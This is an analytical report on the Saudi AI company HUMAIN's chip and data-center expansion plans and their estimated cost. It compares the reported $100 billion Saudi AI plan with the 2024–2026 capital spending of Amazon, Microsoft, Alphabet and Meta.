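In October 2026 HUMAIN announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the details, most of them from The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026):

- 14 MW of Blackwell chips, about 6,000 GPUs, with installation starting in the last quarter of 2026
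- 50 MW of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips for an unnamed American customer, with a target date of June 2027
- 20 MW of Vera Rubin chips for HUMAIN's own cloud, due in July or August 2027

The two Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements, and HUMAIN did not disclose a contract value or say whether the 84 MW was additional to its earlier targets. Part of it almost certainly was not, because the 1.1 MW already running, the 14 MW and the 20 MW add up to exactly 35.1 MW, HUMAIN's September target for its cloud. Only the 50 MW for the American customer would then be new, and even that could belong to an older plan, such as the 500 MW data center for xAI.

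This expansion could also exceed the licensing limit. The 27,000 GPUs are below the limit of 35,000, but a Vera Rubin chip presumably counts as more than one GB300. If the 18,000 GB300s from the May 2025 plan with Nvidia are additional, the total is 45,000 chips. HUMAIN would need further approval to install them all, unless it has already received it or its customers obtain their own.

AMD's next phase is larger and less certain. AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN plan to install up to 250 MW through their joint venture, starting in 2027, with the first capacity available in the second half of that year. In November 2025 the partners described a first phase of 100 MW and said the venture would begin operations in 2026. The phase has since grown, and its start has apparently been delayed. The partners still expect to reach up to 1 GW by 2030.

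HUMAIN will need data centers for these chips. It has begun work with the Saudi developer DataVolt on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The cloud company Nebius may take up to half of that first phase. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* calls the agreement a "preliminary framework", so HUMAIN can't yet count on the revenue.

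In October 2026, HUMAIN was still looking for a contractor for a 100 MW data center in Riyadh, with an option to expand to 200 MW. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) put the contract's estimated value at $1 billion. HUMAIN had reportedly begun building in Riyadh in 2025, and it is unclear whether the 100 MW data center is a separate site or a later stage of that project.

The Nvidia and AMD plans total up to 334 MW of chips, and the Oxagon and Riyadh projects would provide buildings with 200 MW of capacity. Adding the two figures could count some capacity twice, because the chips may go into those buildings.

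The war with Iran may have contributed to HUMAIN's delays in 2026, or the company may have promised too much. American and Israeli strikes began in February 2026, shortly before HUMAIN's first data centers were due to open. In September, HUMAIN said it was still on schedule, but it was referring to its targets for 2030 and 2034.

### The cost of 3 gigawatts by 2030

The press release on the Aramco deal gives HUMAIN a new target of 3 GW of data-center capacity by 2030, up from 1.9 GW as recently as September. It does not explain the increase. Some of it may come from capacity that the two owners are transferring to the company, such as the Groq data center in Dammam, which HUMAIN would not have to build.

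HUMAIN has not published a budget for the 3 GW, but its recent contracts allow a rough estimate. The Riyadh tender covers engineering, procurement and construction at $10 million per megawatt. The AMD deal of May 2025 allowed up to $10 billion for 500 MW, or $20 million per megawatt, and appears to include both chips and data centers. Adding the Infra loans to the Riyadh construction cost gives a third estimate of about $22 million per megawatt, since the loans provide $11.7 million per megawatt for GPUs and about $0.4 million for the grid.

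| Basis | What it covers | Per megawatt | For 3 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh tender | Construction, without AI chips | $10 million | $30 billion |
| AMD deal | Chips and data centers, as a ceiling | $20 million | $60 billion |
| Riyadh tender plus Infra loans | Construction, GPUs and grid | $22.1 million | $66 billion |

The last two estimates are close, although they come from different companies and years. Both could be too low, because the AMD figure is from 2025 and lenders often finance only part of a purchase, so the GPUs may cost more than the Infra loan suggests. The tender also helps explain Amin's estimate of $77 billion for 6.6 GW. That is $11.7 million per megawatt, only a little more than construction alone, which supports the guess that he left out most of the chips.

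Aramco's cash and the full Infra loans come to $3.3 billion. At $20 million per megawatt, this would pay for about 163 MW, or 5% of the target. If HUMAIN also raises the entire $2.5 billion fund, the total will be $5.8 billion, still less than a tenth of $60 billion.

These sums exclude whatever the PIF has already invested and whatever AMD, Cisco and DataVolt will pay toward their joint projects. HUMAIN would also pay much less if its tenants brought their own chips. It might then need only the $30 billion for construction, and the $3.3 billion would cover 11% of that.

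To reach 3 GW by the end of 2030, HUMAIN would have to add an average of about 750 MW a year from 2027, more than one and a half times the country's capacity in early 2026. At $20 million per megawatt, that would cost $15 billion a year, nearly six times what Aramco agreed to pay in 2026.

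## How the Saudi sums compare with US hyperscaler spending, 2024 to 2026

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent $251 billion on capex in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, and they plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. If Saudi Arabia spread the $100 billion from Bloomberg's 2024 report over five years, its annual spending would equal 8.0% of the four companies' 2024 total and 2.7% of their 2026 plan. Meta, the smallest spender of the four, spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the amount HUMAIN would need each year to reach 3 GW by 2030 (about $15 billion).

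### What the four companies spend

Charles Fitzgerald has tracked these companies' capex for a decade on his website, Platformonomics. He uses calendar years and includes finance leases, a form of borrowing in which a company pays for servers over their useful life. The 2024 figures below come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The 2026 plans, as they stood after third-quarter results, come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The 2026 shares use the midpoint of each range.

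| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $83.9 billion (33%) | $134.7 billion (32%) | $220 billion (30%) |
| Microsoft | $75.6 billion (30%) | $118 billion (28%) | $170 billion (23%) |
| Alphabet | $52.5 billion (21%) | $91.5 billion (22%) | $195–205 billion (27%) |
| Meta | $39.2 billion (16%) | $72.2 billion (17%) | $135–145 billion (19%) |
| Total | $251 billion | $416 billion | $720–740 billion |

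By the end of September the four companies had spent over $515 billion, about 70% of the 2026 plan, and they may not spend the rest by the end of the year. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter and would need to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Meta would need to spend at least $49 billion, 40% more than in the third quarter, although it has just raised the lower end of its spending range by $5 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*). Microsoft has already faced delays in capacity it expected from other companies (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

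In January the companies' spending guidance totaled a little over $640 billion. After first-quarter results it was between $695 billion and $725 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), so the $725 billion figure from that spring is the top of a range. In July *Follow the CAPEX* put the total above $735 billion, apparently because it still counted Microsoft at $190 billion rather than the company's latest figure of $170 billion.

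None of the four companies has given a dollar figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending will likely reach $1 trillion, a rise of 37%, which is about half the 2026 growth rate.

### Why published totals differ

*The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (Axios, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of $359 billion for 2025, $57 billion less than Platformonomics' count. Axios doesn't explain the method, but finance leases probably account for much of the gap. Microsoft acquired about $29 billion of equipment through them in 2025, which many counts leave out. Meta's capex figure includes principal payments on finance leases (Meta, second-quarter results, 2026), and Alphabet doesn't use such leases. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio,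 2026) puts Amazon's figure at $128 billion, compared with $134.7 billion in Platformonomics' count.

Fiscal years can also distort a comparison. Microsoft's year ends in June, so its results for July to September 2026 belong to the first quarter of fiscal 2027. The company had forecast spending $80 billion in the fiscal year ending in June 2025, but it spent $118 billion in calendar 2025. A table that mixes fiscal and calendar years could be off by tens of billions of dollars.

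Some totals include more companies, most often Oracle. According to Platformonomics, the bank Morgan Stanley counts 11 hyperscalers and the research firm Synergy Research counts 21.

Not all the money is for AI, either. Amazon buys warehouses, trucks, robots and satellites, and AWS accounted for 72% of its capex in 2025 and about 65% in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's servers run Search and YouTube as well as AI models. Microsoft is more specific about what it buys. Roughly three quarters of its third-quarter capex went to short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

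Capex figures also err in the other direction, because they leave out rented capacity. Microsoft pays smaller cloud companies billions of dollars to use their GPUs and books the cost as an operating expense. Meta owns only 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease the buildings when they are ready. Likewise, if a hyperscaler leased a data center from HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, the construction would be HUMAIN's capex and the rent would be the hyperscaler's operating expense.

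These choices change the result by less than one percentage point. Spending of $20 billion a year equals 4.8% of Platformonomics' total for 2025, 5.3% of that total without Amazon's spending outside AWS, and 5.6% of Bloomberg's total. The result depends far more on how long the Saudi spending is assumed to last.

### Turning $100 billion into an annual figure

The $100 billion equals 40% of the hyperscalers' total capex in 2024 and 24% in 2025. Those percentages would be meaningful only if Saudi Arabia spent the whole sum within twelve months, and Bloomberg's sources gave no timeline. The hyperscalers spent each of those totals in a single year, and they had also spent most of their planned 2026 capex by October.

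Spending can also easily fall short of a ceiling, whereas hyperscalers have often spent more than their guidance. Early in 2025, Amazon's guidance for the year was $105 billion and Alphabet's was $75 billion. Amazon spent 28% more than its guidance and Alphabet 22% more.

A fair comparison requires assuming how many years the Saudi spending will cover. Five years is reasonable because HUMAIN's May 2025 plans with Nvidia and AMD both ran for five years. Ten years is closer to the timeline of HUMAIN's 2034 capacity target. Both versions below assume equal spending every year, although a real construction program would probably start slowly and peak later. The 2026 column uses $730 billion, the middle of the planned range.

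| The reported $100 billion | Against 2024 | Against 2025 | Against 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over five years, $20 billion a year | 8.0% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Over ten years, $10 billion a year | 4.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Whole sum, in days of the four companies' capex | 146 days | 88 days | 50 days |

The Saudi figure is the same in every column, but its size relative to hyperscaler spending fell by about two thirds in two years because that spending nearly tripled. The plan would have to be worth $290 billion to be as large relative to that spending in 2026 as it was in 2024. At their third-quarter 2026 pace, the four companies spend $100 billion in about 44 days. If their spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027, $20 billion a year will be 2.0% of their total.

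The sums tied to named companies are much smaller. AMD and HUMAIN's deal is worth up to $10 billion over five years, or at most $2 billion a year on average, which is 0.3% of the four companies' 2026 spending plan. Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash for HUMAIN is 0.4% of the plan. The estimated $15 billion a year for HUMAIN's 3 GW target would be 2.1%, but HUMAIN has not raised that money.

Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031, including $924 billion in future purchases and $152 billion in leases and other obligations, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The whole Saudi $100 billion, also a multi-year total, would be about 9% of that, and Alphabet has already signed the agreements behind its figure. The comparison is imperfect because Alphabet's commitments include energy and inventory, some of it for chip systems that it sells to customers. The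 commitments also should not be added to Alphabet's capex guidance, since many of the purchases will become capex when the equipment arrives.

### Reasons the comparison may understate Saudi Arabia's weight

Spending of $20 billion a year would be a serious sum if a state concentrated it on one company and a few sites, because the hyperscalers divide their money among many countries and businesses. It is half of what Meta spent in 2024 and still 14% of what Meta now plans to spend. Platformonomics' comparisons imply that Oracle's capex over its whole history through 2025 was $40 billion to $50 billion, so a single Saudi company with $100 billion would have had about twice as much to spend.

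HUMAIN's disclosed financing falls far short of $20 billion a year. Aramco's cash for 2026 is less than 2% of what Meta plans to spend. Platformonomics describes turning capital spending into computing capacity as a multi-year process even for experienced companies, and notes that Google needed more than a year after ChatGPT's success to speed up its construction substantially. HUMAIN is new to this work, and its first data centers have run late.

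Partners and lenders could multiply the state's money. If the Saudi state supplied the entire $100 billion and partners matched every dollar, the total would be $40 billion a year over five years, or 5.5% of the 2026 plan. This assumption is generous because Bloomberg's figure may already include the partners' contributions. The hyperscalers can also raise outside money, and much more of it. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes as its third-quarter capex exceeded its operating cash flow. Those sales raised more than twelve times as much as Aramco's cash and HUMAIN's loans from the state lender Infra combined.

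Heavy borrowing could eventually slow the hyperscalers' spending, which would make Saudi Arabia's larger by comparison. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was $62 billion in the twelve months to September, down 70% from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. A state fund can wait longer for a return than shareholders usually will. But the PIF is also trying to limit what it puts into its companies, and the hyperscalers' plans for 2027 do not point to a slowdown.

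Saudi Arabia's cheap energy could make a dollar buy more computing there, but electricity is mostly an operating cost, and cheap power does not make accelerators cheaper. The Saudis expect to save 30% on serving AI software. If that saving applied to the whole build-out, which is too favorable an assumption, $20 billion would buy what costs $28.6 billion in the US, equivalent to 3.9% of the 2026 plan. Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centers. If HUMAIN had the same mix and saved 30% only on the data centers, its $20 billion would be equivalent to about 3.1%. Cheap power could still help HUMAIN attract tenants and keep its machines profitable for longer, but capex figures do not measure these benefits.

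The stronger argument is that the projects are large for Saudi Arabia. A single 500 MW project would more than double the 467 MW of data-center capacity that the kingdom had in early 2026. This would be a large change for its electricity grid, its technology industry and its ability to keep sensitive data at home, regardless of how much US companies spend. It would not make Saudi Arabia a large part of the world's AI build-out, though. At $20 million per megawatt, the project would cost $10 billion, about five days of the four companies' planned spending for 2026.

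### Reasons the comparison may overstate it

The 2.7% figure assumes spending at the top of the range that Bloomberg's sources gave. At the bottom, $50 billion over five years, the share is 1.4%. The $3.3 billion disclosed for 2026, from Aramco and Infra, is less than 0.5% of the hyperscalers' planned spending, even if HUMAIN draws and spends all of it within the year. The PIF's own contributions are not public, so actual spending could be higher. But to reach $20 billion in 2026, the PIF or other backers would have had to provide nearly $17 billion more, and the construction HUMAIN has disclosed is far too small to account for that.

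Some of the money in the HUMAIN deals is American. If AMD paid half of the $10 billion in its deal, the Saudi share would be $1 billion a year, or 0.14% of the $730 billion that the hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Amazon's capex presumably includes whatever AWS spends on its buildings and servers in the AI Zone, so treating the full $5 billion-plus as Saudi spending would count some of the same dollars on both sides of the comparison. Correcting for this would have a negligible effect on the hyperscalers' total but could remove a large part of the Saudi sum.

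Export licenses limit how fast HUMAIN can spend on its own chips. At $20 million per megawatt, the 35,000 chips approved in November 2025 and their data centers would cost about $1.9 billion, less than a tenth of a year's spending at the assumed pace. HUMAIN could spend more if Washington has approved further purchases, if tenants bring chips under their own licenses, or if it builds in the US, where it does not need an export license. It could also build data centers and grid connections in Saudi Arabia before it has licenses for the chips to fill them. At the price of its Riyadh tender, though, $20 billion would pay to build 2 GW in a single year, two thirds of its 2030 target.
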